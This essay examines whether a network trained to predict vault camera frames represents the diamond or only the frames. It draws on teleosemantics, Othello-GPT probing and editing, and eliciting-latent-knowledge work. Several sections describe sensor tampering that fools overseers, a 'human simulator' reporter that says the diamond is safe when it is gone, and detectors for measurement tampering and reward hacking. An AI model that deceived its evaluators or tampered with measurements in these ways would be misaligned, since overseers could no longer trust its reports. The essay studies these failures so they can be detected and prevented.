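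The main weakness of Bergman's view is that it gives no single verdict on *x* when the frames don't match the diamond, which is when the vault's owner would most want one. The version of teleosemantics in the 2024 paper also allows the frog's state to represent the image on its retina, which most theorists find implausible, and Bergman doesn't decide whether to accept this content or adopt a stricter theory that excludes it. The frame is the predictor's equivalent of the retinal image, so a stricter theory might exclude the frame as well, but the reason for excluding it would have to apply to a system rewarded only for matching frames.

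## What prediction alone makes a network keep track of

Training a network to predict frames doesn't guarantee that it will contain a variable that tracks the diamond, though both sides of the dispute about *x* assume that it has one. Training rewards the network for distinguishing between past recordings only when the difference changes the forecast.

Suppose two kinds of past footage are equally common. After one kind, the next frame shows a diamond 90% of the time, and after the other, 50% of the time. A predictor that distinguishes them can forecast 0.9 and 0.5, for an average loss of about 0.51. A predictor that treats them alike can do no better than forecast 0.7 for both, for a loss of about 0.61. But if both kinds led to a diamond 90% of the time, treating them alike would not increase the loss.

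The same applies to frames further ahead. A predictor can merge two pasts, *h* and *h′*, without loss if

$$P(f \mid h, a) = P(f \mid h', a)$$

for every plan *a* and every sequence of future frames *f*.

Suppose the footage shows a thief swapping the diamond for a glass copy. If the copy looks the same from every angle, and no plan ever does anything that would reveal the difference, then the forecasts are the same as if the swap had never happened. An ideal predictor can therefore drop the swap from its record, even though the camera filmed all of it and it matters greatly to the owner.

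The predictor has to keep track of whether the diamond was swapped for glass as long as a plan might have the robot arm drag the gem across a window, because a diamond would leave a deep scratch and glass wouldn't. It might also need to keep track of the swap if thieves steal diamonds and leave copies alone, since a copy would then be more likely to be there tomorrow.

A trained network may keep track of more or less than an ideal predictor needs. A difference between two pasts that affects only one video in a million adds so little to the gradient that the network may never learn it. The network may also keep a difference it doesn't need, because treating the two pasts as the same wouldn't reduce the loss.

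### States made of forecasts

The usual way to describe a system one can't fully observe is to list its possible hidden states and give each a probability. In 2001 the computer scientists Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed an alternative, the predictive state representation, which consists entirely of forecasts of what one would observe after taking certain actions. They call each pairing of actions with observations a test.

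Suppose the diamond is in a closed box, and every night there is a 10% chance that a thief takes it. In terms of hidden states, the probability that the diamond is in the box starts at 1, then falls to 0.9 after one night and 0.81 after two. In terms of tests, the same numbers are the probability that the camera will show a diamond if somebody opens the box. The rule for updating them is also the same, but the second description doesn't include where the diamond is.

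Now suppose the box might contain a diamond, a glass copy or nothing, and thieves can't tell the diamond from the copy. The table gives the probability of each result in each hidden state.

| Test | Diamond | Glass copy | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box: a gem appears | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drag the contents across a window: a deep scratch appears | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody ever uses the window, the predictor needs only the first test. It then tracks one number instead of the two that the hidden states require (the third follows because the probabilities add up to 1). If the window is available, the predictor needs both tests. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that when a finite list of hidden states describes a system, some list of tests that is no longer also describes it.

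One can calculate the forecasts from the probabilities of the hidden states:

$$P(\text{test} \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(\text{test} \mid s)$$

If the probabilities are 0.5 for a diamond, 0.4 for a copy and 0.1 for an empty box, then a gem will appear with probability 0.9 and a scratch with probability 0.5. The state probabilities can also be calculated from these predictions. For example, the probability of a copy is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. When the tests distinguish all the hidden states, the state probabilities and the predictions contain the same information.

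A description in terms of possible frames can therefore be as short as one in terms of objects, or shorter, so simplicity gives little reason to say that *x* represents the diamond. But the equivalence doesn't show that *x* represents frames either, because the same number fits both descriptions.

### Beliefs about a hidden machine

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether a network trained on prediction tracks hidden states. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on symbols from an imaginary machine with three hidden states. The network received only the symbols.

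An observer who knew how the machine worked would keep a probability for each state and update all three after every symbol. Suppose the states start equally likely, and the symbol A comes up 80% of the time in the first state and 10% of the time in each of the others. After an A, the probabilities that the machine was in each state are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Three probabilities that add to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this machine, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

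Shai and colleagues recorded the network's activity for every input and looked for a flat, two-dimensional slice of it that matched the triangle. They found one, and the activity in it closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was closer when the loss was lower.

So the network's activity reflected what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden machine, but it may equally have reflected what that observer would forecast. Forecasts are weighted sums of the beliefs, so if the hidden states lead to different forecasts, plotting enough forecasts gives the same fractal, but stretched or tilted. A method that looks for a flat slice therefore can't distinguish beliefs from forecasts.

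The match also doesn't show that the network uses this pattern. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a state that carries information, one that carries it in a form that later processing could easily use, and one that affects what the system does. The fractal is evidence of the first two. To establish the third, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

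### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, such as "A4", from the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs over. The training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board. The main training set was 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

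The network's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time, and it hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network without any of the games that began with it. That network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

A list of moves doesn't give each disc's current colour, and a disc can flip several times in a game. To test whether the network tracked the colours, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Simpler, linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the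 network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work well when they are trained to detect this distinction.

Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the network:

1. They gave the network part of a game and used a probe to read the board from its activity.
2. They chose one square and adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe reported that the disc there had changed colour.
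3. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original disc.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

On average, each set of predictions contained 0.12 errors, counting both legal moves left out and illegal moves included. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68. Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

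This is strong evidence that later layers use the board variables to compute the legal moves. Those layers are a consumer several steps before the output, and they succeeded during training when the variables matched the actual board.

Later work suggests that the result doesn't depend on one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that they learned very similar board features. But agreement between networks doesn't show what those features represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point about the claim that large models are converging on a single representation of reality. In the vault, two predictors could agree perfectly because both track the diamond or because both track the same pattern in the frames.

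### Boards that allow the same moves

Researchers can also use Othello to test for merging, because two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. A network that only has to predict the next move could treat such boards alike.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this by giving trained networks a new task. They made 100 small datasets of boards, with each board randomly labeled 0 or 1. They trained a copy of the network on each dataset and checked how that copy labeled boards outside the dataset. If the copies keep giving two different boards the same label, the original network presumably treated those boards as similar.

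Vafa and colleagues scored how well a network separates different boards, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. Four other kinds of network also scored higher for pairs with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. These networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect boards frequently matched those on the real ones.

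The merging was only partial, and the test measures what a network easily learns afterwards, which may differ from what its activity contains. The probes had recovered nearly every square. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) helps explain how both results can be true. It compares squares that affect the legal next moves with squares that don't. Probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately, especially in deeper layers, but still better than chance.

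Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training can teach a transformer to encode something at a given point in a sequence:

- In direct learning, it improves the very next prediction.
- In pre-caching, it improves later predictions, which draw on activity from earlier points.
- In circuit sharing, it is useful at other points in the sequence, and the network applies the same weights at every point.

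Researchers trained the same network twice from the same starting weights. In the second run, they measured how far each kind of learning moved the network towards its final way of encoding each square. For irrelevant squares, they couldn't distinguish the effect of direct learning from zero (the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.69 to 2.74). The effects of pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive.

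Pre-caching can improve prediction considerably. When Rofin and colleagues blocked it in small networks trained on children's stories, the average loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29.

If a predictor for the vault works similarly, it could learn to keep track of a swap long before anyone drags the gem across a window. Circuit sharing suggests that weights that learned to tell copies from diamonds in videos where the difference mattered would also operate in videos where it didn't. The network could then distinguish a copy from a diamond even when nothing in the rest of the video depended on the difference. But if the difference never affected a frame in any video, none of the three kinds of learning would reward the network for keeping track of it, though traces might survive by accident.

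### Orbits without gravity

For Othello-GPT, tracking the hidden structure was the natural way to predict well. Planets are a harder test, because there is more than one way to predict where they will go. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse, which is enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that pulls the planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

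Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a simple formula that fitted its outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong, and three left out the distance between the planet and its star. When they ran the same search on a much simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

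Merging does not seem to explain this. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so it is hard to infer their masses from their orbits, even though the force depends on mass. But Vafa and colleagues included the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the training data, so the network could learn the effect of the masses, and only the distance was left to vary.

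Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, which it did poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

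Two positions are enough in principle. If $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position at step *i*, and steps are a short time $\Delta t$ apart, then

$$\mathbf r_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_i|^3}\,\mathbf r_i$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. *GM* measures the strength of the star's gravity. In these simulations *GM* is 1 and $\Delta t$ is 0.2, so at a distance of 1 the bend is 0.04.

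A network given only two positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with a linear probe reaching an *R*² of about 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). In a network given 100 positions, the *R*² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the *R*² for the dimensions of the ellipse was about 0.998. This network also predicted the orbits more accurately than the two-position network.

With the same data and training objective, the length of the network's memory determined whether it tracked something like Newton's force or the curve of Kepler's orbits, and the curve gave better forecasts. A predictor with a long record of the vault might likewise do best by continuing patterns in the footage, without a separate variable for what produces them.

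Even in the two-position network, a probe still can't distinguish the force from the bend in the next stretch of the path, because in these simulations the two are the same apart from a constant factor. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't edit the encoded force, so their experiment shows that the information is there in a convenient form but not that the network uses it.

### Does Othello-GPT represent a board?

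Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the editing experiments to support their tentative view that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. They argue that there are far more ways to describe a situation in words than there are situations, so a network can save a great deal of capacity by tracking the situation and working out the words from it. Training therefore favours states that track the situation.

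According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this happened in Othello-GPT. Certain patterns of activity developed because they carried information about the board, which helped the network predict legal moves. Carrying that information became their function, so whether the patterns are correct depends on the actual state of the game. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim mainly for limited domains such as games, which have fixed pieces, positions and rules.

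Under the rules of Othello, a list of moves determines what is on every square of the board. No edit or probe could therefore find Othello-GPT in a state that was right about the moves so far but wrong about the board. The vault is different, because someone could replace the diamond with a hologram without changing the frames.

It is also doubtful that the board was a distal object at all. A program generated the 20 million games, so there were no physical discs, and the board was just the position that the moves produced under the rules.

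A better test would use games between people. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and in such a game a player might forget to flip a disc without anyone noticing. Later moves would then depend on the discs on the table, which would no longer match the board that the rules imply. If a network could infer the mistake from the odd moves that followed and adjust its board variables to fit, there would be a stronger case that those variables represented the physical board. But this case would resemble the swap that a scratched window reveals, because the network could detect the mistake only if it affected the recorded moves.

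Another gap in the argument from efficiency is that it compares tracking a situation only with memorising sequences, which is clearly worse. Predictive state representations are a third option, at least as compact as a list of hidden states and more compact when several hidden states lead to the same forecasts. Efficiency therefore explains why a network would summarise the past, but not why it would do so in terms of diamonds.

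The results on merging suggest that neither of the obvious descriptions may fit what a network tracks. If Othello-GPT partly groups together boards that allow the same moves, its states may represent something like *a board on which these moves are legal*, rather than the full board or the list of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such systems may have partly "alien" contents that don't line up with human concepts. For *x*, the equivalent content would be *a diamond, or anything that would look like one after every plan in the footage*.

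## Sensor tampering, where the frame and the diamond come apart

On ordinary footage, a variable in the network is accurate on the same occasions whether it represents the diamond or the next frame. If the lamp breaks, the frame no longer shows whether the diamond is there, but the owner can see from the dark picture that something is wrong. Tampering can make the frame misleading about the diamond without giving the owner any such sign.

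### A thousand episodes

Suppose the training footage has 1,000 episodes, and the network only has to predict whether the last frame of each will show a diamond. The earlier frames and the planned actions always contain enough information to work out what will happen.

| What happens | Episodes | Diamond there? | Frame shows a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | 90 | No | No |
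| A thief takes it and puts a screen with its picture over the lens | 10 | No | Yes |

Take a network that tracks the diamond and nothing else. When its variable is high, it can safely forecast a diamond with probability 1. When the variable is low, the frame still shows a diamond in 10 episodes out of 100, so the best forecast is 0.1. That costs −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, in each of the 10 episodes with a screen, and −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, in each of the 90 plain thefts. The average loss is

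$$\frac{10 \times 2.303 + 90 \times 0.105}{1000} \approx 0.0325$$

nats per episode (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural).

A network can reduce this to zero in two ways. It can have a single variable that tracks the frame, high in 910 episodes and low in 90. Or it can have one variable for the diamond and another for tampering, and predict a frame showing a diamond whenever either is high.

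Ignoring the screens therefore increases a network's training loss, though not by much. A network that used only the fact that 91% of frames show a diamond would have a loss of about 0.3025 nats per episode, and tracking the diamond alone removes 89% of that. The two perfect solutions both have zero loss and zero gradient, so training doesn't favor either one. If networks tend to find one rather than the other, the reason must lie in something like their architecture or their starting weights.

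Researchers could tell the two networks apart by looking at the 10 episodes with a screen, where the frame variable is high and the diamond variable is low. These episodes also make it hard to maintain that the diamond variable represents the coming frame, because the variable was low even though the frame showed a diamond and the network predicted the frame correctly.

Someone who favours the frame reading could say that the variable represents what an *uncovered* camera would show. But nobody recorded such a frame in those 10 episodes, so this version gives up what made the frame reading attractive, which was that it named what the loss compared with the forecast. They could also say that the diamond and tampering variables jointly represent the frame and that neither has content of its own. That is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't explain why one of them follows the diamond so closely.

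### Three kinds of tampering

On a historical theory, the verdict depends partly on whether that kind of tampering occurred during training. The table gives the verdicts for all three kinds, with separate rows for the two networks when the tampering occurred during training.

| Tampering | State of the variable | If it represents the diamond | If it represents the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, network with a frame variable | High | Wrong | Right |
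| Seen in training, network with diamond and tampering variables | Diamond variable low | Right | Wrong |
| First met after training | High | Wrong | Right |
| Never shows in any frame | High | Wrong | Right |

If another thief uses the same sort of screen as in the training footage, neither network is in error on Millikan's theory, because each variable is doing what it did when it helped. The frame variable was high on 10 successful occasions when there was no diamond, so its consumer didn't need a diamond to succeed. The diamond variable was low on the same 10 occasions, and its consumer succeeded by combining it with the tampering variable.

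Under the theory, a network can still misrepresent familiar kinds of tampering even when its loss is low. Suppose the network with two variables registers neither the theft nor the screen. Its diamond variable stays high, its tampering variable stays low, and it predicts a frame that shows a diamond. The frame does show one, so the loss is almost zero, but both variables are wrong. Their errors cancel out, as when the wind blows a misdirected bee onto the nectar.

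Tampering that first appears after training is more worrying, because the search examines so many plans that it may select a new trick whose video looks good. If we remove the 10 episodes with screens from the training footage, the network can reach zero loss with a single variable, *d*, that is high in the 900 episodes where the diamond stays and low in the 90 thefts. If somebody then fixes a photograph over the lens, *d* goes high.

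In the similar case of the bacteria and the bar magnet, there is an error on Millikan's theory because the bacteria needed water with little oxygen and didn't get it. The output head needed a matching frame, and this time it gets one. So *d* counts as mistaken only if the explanation of its 990 past successes has to include the diamond, and with one fixed camera the frame explains them just as well. On Millikan's theory, then, *d* is probably not mistaken, even though this is the case where the vault's owner would most want it to count as an error.

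*d* might instead go low if the network can track the theft but can't account for the photograph. The network then predicts an empty pedestal and gets a large loss. *d* is wrong on the frame reading but right on the diamond reading, which places the fault in the later layers because they predict the frame as if nothing were covering the lens.

How a system responds to a faulty sensor can depend on what its answers were checked against in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's report. After training, the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the system's answers are scored against observations from a different station, an ideally capable system will stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. The camera predictor,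 by contrast, is scored only against what the camera recorded.

The last kind of tampering never leaves a trace in any frame. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect glass copy this way, *d* stays high and every later forecast comes true. Millikan's theory doesn't require errors to be detectable, so it could in principle count *d* as wrong.

Whether *d* is wrong when it is high for a copy depends on when the swaps began. If all 900 gems in the training footage were diamonds, someone who accepts distal content can say that *d* represents a diamond and is now mistaken. If 300 of them were copies, *d* helped just as much when it was high for a copy. Those successes had at most a sparkling, gem-shaped object in common, so *d* is still right.

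### Two reporters

A network whose forecasts respond to tampering may be unable to tell anyone about it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered the output of 19 language models while the models were writing their answers. In all 19, the text after the change became more surprising by the model's own probabilities. Almost none of the models reported any interference, and those that did mention something odd put it down to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. (The rise in surprise shows only that the new text fitted badly, not that the models had a variable for tampering.)

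Christiano and colleagues propose to close this gap with a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on episodes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, hoping it will also answer honestly about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce.

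The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds where the predictor places the diamond and reports which description applies.

The human simulator uses only the earlier video, the planned actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

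Suppose people label the 990 episodes without screens. Both reporters correctly output "yes" for 900 of them and "no" for 90. Their outputs differ only on the other 10 episodes, where the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes". If people also label those 10 from the video, all of the translator's answers will be marked wrong and none of the simulator's will, so the extra labels count against the translator.

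Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every ideally capable system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that training does not favour some ideally capable systems over others. The second result therefore does not rule out methods that favour honest reporters on other grounds. The proofs also assume that the system and its developers share a list of variables, which in the vault would mean assuming that the system has a variable for the diamond.

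One possible ground for choosing between a translator and a simulator is how early each can answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but a simulator can answer only after the predictor has also computed whether the camera will show the rip. Penalising reporters that depend on the later stages of the predictor's computation should therefore favour the translator.

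But they also found a counterexample, in which another robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A dishonest reporter can stop there and say "yes", before an honest one can answer.

A different approach is to tell the system how easily its evaluator is fooled. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a language model to judge whether people's answers to one-digit additions were correct. The training also rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers. The size of this reward depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, and each prompt stated the amount. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was strict, which had never been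 the case in training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information in its prompts.

The method worked in six of the nine training runs and failed in the other three, a split that the average doesn't show. Addition is also an easy case, since the model can presumably predict what a strict evaluator would say about 3 + 4. For the vault, it would have to extrapolate to an evaluator who can detect tricks that no person detected during training.

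### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues use John Conway's Game of Life to model the two reporters more precisely. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead.

In the model this grid is the whole world, and the people in it see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. From these counts they have developed a theory of objects. Type A has four cells and stays still, D has five and moves diagonally, and E has thirteen and moves horizontally or vertically at twice D's speed. The people classify anything else as "active" or "stable", and they have noticed that active regions emit a D on about 2% of steps.

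The predictor keeps the possible histories of the grid's cells that fit the counts so far and uses them to forecast the next counts.

Suppose the counts suggest that five live cells have crossed from one block to another, and somebody asks whether there is a D at a particular place. Each reporter has its own way of answering:

- The direct translator looks for the five-cell pattern at that place in each history and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it.
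- The human simulator calculates the counts that each history would produce, works out how likely a person who saw those counts would think a D was, and averages the results.

If a D is present in only 20% of the predictor's histories, and something else produces the same counts in the rest, the translator outputs 0.2. The simulator outputs 0.95 if those counts would make a person 95% sure that a D is present.

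The model also shows why preferring simple reporters may not help. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for every type of object. If a D had a million cells instead of five, the stored pattern would be about 200,000 times as large, while people's rules for how a D behaves would grow much less. So beyond some size, the simulator is the simpler reporter.

The model assumes an answer to the question of what a predictor's states are about, so it doesn't help to decide that question. Christiano and colleagues stipulate that the predictor has learned the true rules and that its states are probabilities of histories of cells. The training data consisted of counts, so by the argument for frames, the states of a real network trained this way would be about counts. The model does show that honest reporting can be hard to train even when everyone agrees what the states mean.

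### Looking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* later used the same game to develop a possible remedy. It describes two hypothetical sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%, usually because a glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally, has passed over both.

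The proposal is to look inside a model trained on the sensors' readings, find the reason it predicts this pattern, and check whether that reason applies in each new case. If no glider appeared, or something blocked its path, the readings had another cause. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the vault by finding the normal reason the predicted frames show the diamond and testing whether it still holds under a new plan.

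This closely resembles Millikan's use of a Normal explanation, but it examines the predictor's computation rather than the history of a mechanism. It also has a similar difficulty over how much detail to include. If the explanation covers how gliders usually form, a glider that forms in an unusual way will look like an anomaly. The researchers suggest looking for the *latest* common cause of the two sensors' firing, which would be the glider itself and not whatever made it. With several cameras in the vault, the same rule might pick out the diamond, but they aren't sure it would work.

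The method also depends on tampering being rare in training. In their example, the researchers require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the pattern, which lets it leave out unusual causes. In the thousand episodes, 910 frames show a diamond, but a real diamond caused only 900 of them, or 98.9%. An explanation that met a similar threshold for those frames would have to include some of the screens, and might then treat screens as normal.

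### Detecting tampering in practice

Language models are good at recognising tampering when the text they read contains evidence of it. In *RH-Detect* (2026), models read written responses and judged whether each one involved cheating to get a high score. The best model achieved an AUROC of 0.962, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen response with cheating a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 0.5. Four of the stronger models were almost perfect on cases of reward tampering. The vault's owner has a harder task, because the video looks fine.

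*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned that task into a test using short computer programs. In each program, a list called a vault starts with a diamond in it. One part of the code is meant to protect the diamond and another is meant to steal it. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one example of tampering, the diamond is gone, but a rock just as hard remains, and the code has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always indicate a diamond.

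The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always accurate, and 20,000 untrusted ones:

| Untrusted programs | Share |
|---|---|
| Diamond there, all three measurements positive | 40% |
| Diamond gone, all three measurements positive | 10% |
| All three measurements negative | 35% |
| Measurements disagree | 15% |

Roger and colleagues first trained a small language model to predict the measurements, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97. Its training data included the 2,000 programs with successful tampering, so this tampering is of the familiar kind, like the 10 episodes with screens. The researchers then tried to separate these programs from the ones where the diamond was really there, without giving the network labels for which were which.

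One of the researchers' better techniques uses failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe on the network's activity to distinguish the 3,000 programs with conflicting measurements from the trusted ones, hoping it would also detect tampering that had falsified all three measurements.

On the vault programs, this technique and three others beat the simple methods. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. The same technique did best on stories about AI systems that might fake their profits, but was still far from perfect. On functions that passed their tests but might not be correct, none of the new techniques clearly beat the simple ones.

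Even a perfect score on the vault programs wouldn't show that the network has a variable for the diamond. Roger and colleagues excluded from the final test any program where the diamond was present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. Those are the programs on which a diamond variable and a tampering variable would give different answers, so the test can't show which of the two a technique has found. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, since either variable could help discourage tampering.

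*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up post by members of the same group, argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than the general problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Results since then have been mixed. The research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". Detectors that looked for unusual internal activity distinguished the two cases with an average AUROC of 0.95. The test may have been too easy, because a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name "Alice" was missing.

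Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names for each role and testing on different names and harder questions. No detector worked for every model and topic. The best one averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, the averages on topics other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

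Other researchers have looked for truth directly, either by training on easy questions or by using no labels at all. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on data where another feature stood out more than truth. When the task was to identify true political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also tried training sets in which 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe, since malicious commands are rare in practice. No method was reliable across their tests, and combining methods helped only partly.

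In the vault, the content of the video could easily be more conspicuous than the diamond's location, and 990 of the thousand episodes contain no screen. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that handles this sort of ambiguity by learning several concepts that all fit the training data but disagree about new inputs. Applied to those 990 episodes, the method might produce one classifier for the diamond and another for the frame. Someone would still need information from outside the training footage to decide which was which.

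## Whether any training signal could give a variable a distal function

A weighing scale under the pedestal could provide information from outside the footage. Suppose the engineers train the predictor to forecast the scale's reading as well as the next frame. A diamond of two cubic centimetres weighs about seven grams and a glass copy of the same size about five, so their readings would differ even if the copy looked perfect on camera. But a copy with metal hidden inside could also weigh seven grams, and a thief could tamper with the wire from the scale to the computer. By the argument for frames, *d* would then represent frames and scale readings, but still not the diamond.

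The same thing happens with any other signal. Training works on numbers in a computer, and something has to turn the state of the vault into those numbers. If *o* is what the network receives, *s* is the signal that training compares with its output, and θ is its weights, each update has the form

$$\Delta\theta = g(\theta, o, s)$$

The diamond isn't one of the inputs to *g*. If a jeweller examines the gem and types in a verdict, *s* is what the jeweller typed. This leads to a regress, because every attempt to connect training to the diamond only connects it to another of the diamond's effects.

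One reply is that the regress depends on confusing what the training program can detect with what explains its results. On Millikan's theory, a part's function depends on what made earlier parts succeed. The kimu's hill-climbing, for example, spread because of snorf that no kimu needed to notice. Similarly, if the jeweller typed "yes" because there was a diamond, the diamond may belong in the explanation of why training kept *d*, even though the program received only the word.

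One test of this reply is whether the update would have been the same if the diamond had been gone but the signal had been unchanged. It would have been the same for any signal, because the weights, *o*, and *s* together determine the update. So if a signal could give *d* a distal function only when the update would have differed, no signal could give it one.

### The frog fails the same test

Suppose an experimenter fits every frog in a pond with a tube that delivers food to its stomach whenever it snaps, whether or not there is a fly. The frogs would have as many offspring as before, so selection would preserve the snap even without flies. But the frogs' real ancestors had no tubes and lived by eating flies, and what would have happened with tubes doesn't change what a frog's state represents. A theory on which frogs represent food therefore can't require a training signal to pass the test.

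However, the reply proves too much. Diamonds also caused the frames in the original footage, so if being an actual cause of the signal were enough, the ordinary frame loss would already give *d* a distal function, and the breeder's frogs would represent flies.

The wild frog differs from these cases because its tongue carries the fly into its mouth, and the fly then nourishes the frog. In the breeder's colony, the fly only causes the pattern that the breeder checks the snap against. Similarly, the diamond only helps determine the frame that training compares with the forecast, and the network doesn't succeed by doing anything to the diamond.

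This suggests two questions about a training signal. First, which substitutes for the diamond would leave the signal unchanged? Each is a rival candidate for the content of *d*. Second, does the system succeed by acting on the diamond, or only by matching something the diamond caused?

### More sensors

Adding sensors rules out fake diamonds fairly quickly. Something that looks like a diamond from fifty angles, weighs as much, conducts heat as well and scratches glass is very nearly a diamond. Interference with the sensors is harder to rule out, because each new sensor adds another wire that can be tampered with. Christiano and colleagues mention cameras that watch one another, which would make it difficult to tamper with all of them at once. But they also object in principle that an owner who has to keep adding sensors is using them to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed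 to guard it.

Dretske thought a creature could have distal content if it could keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If an animal can always learn further signs of food by conditioning, no fixed list of signs covers everything its state may come to depend on, but all the signs have food in common.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that conditioning ends at death. By then the animal has learned a definite number of signs, so there is a complete list after all. Dretske could include the signs the animal might have learned, but Loewer wasn't sure that this would work. The proposal also seems to imply that innate perception can't be mistaken. Dretske later required this kind of learning only for content that can explain behaviour.

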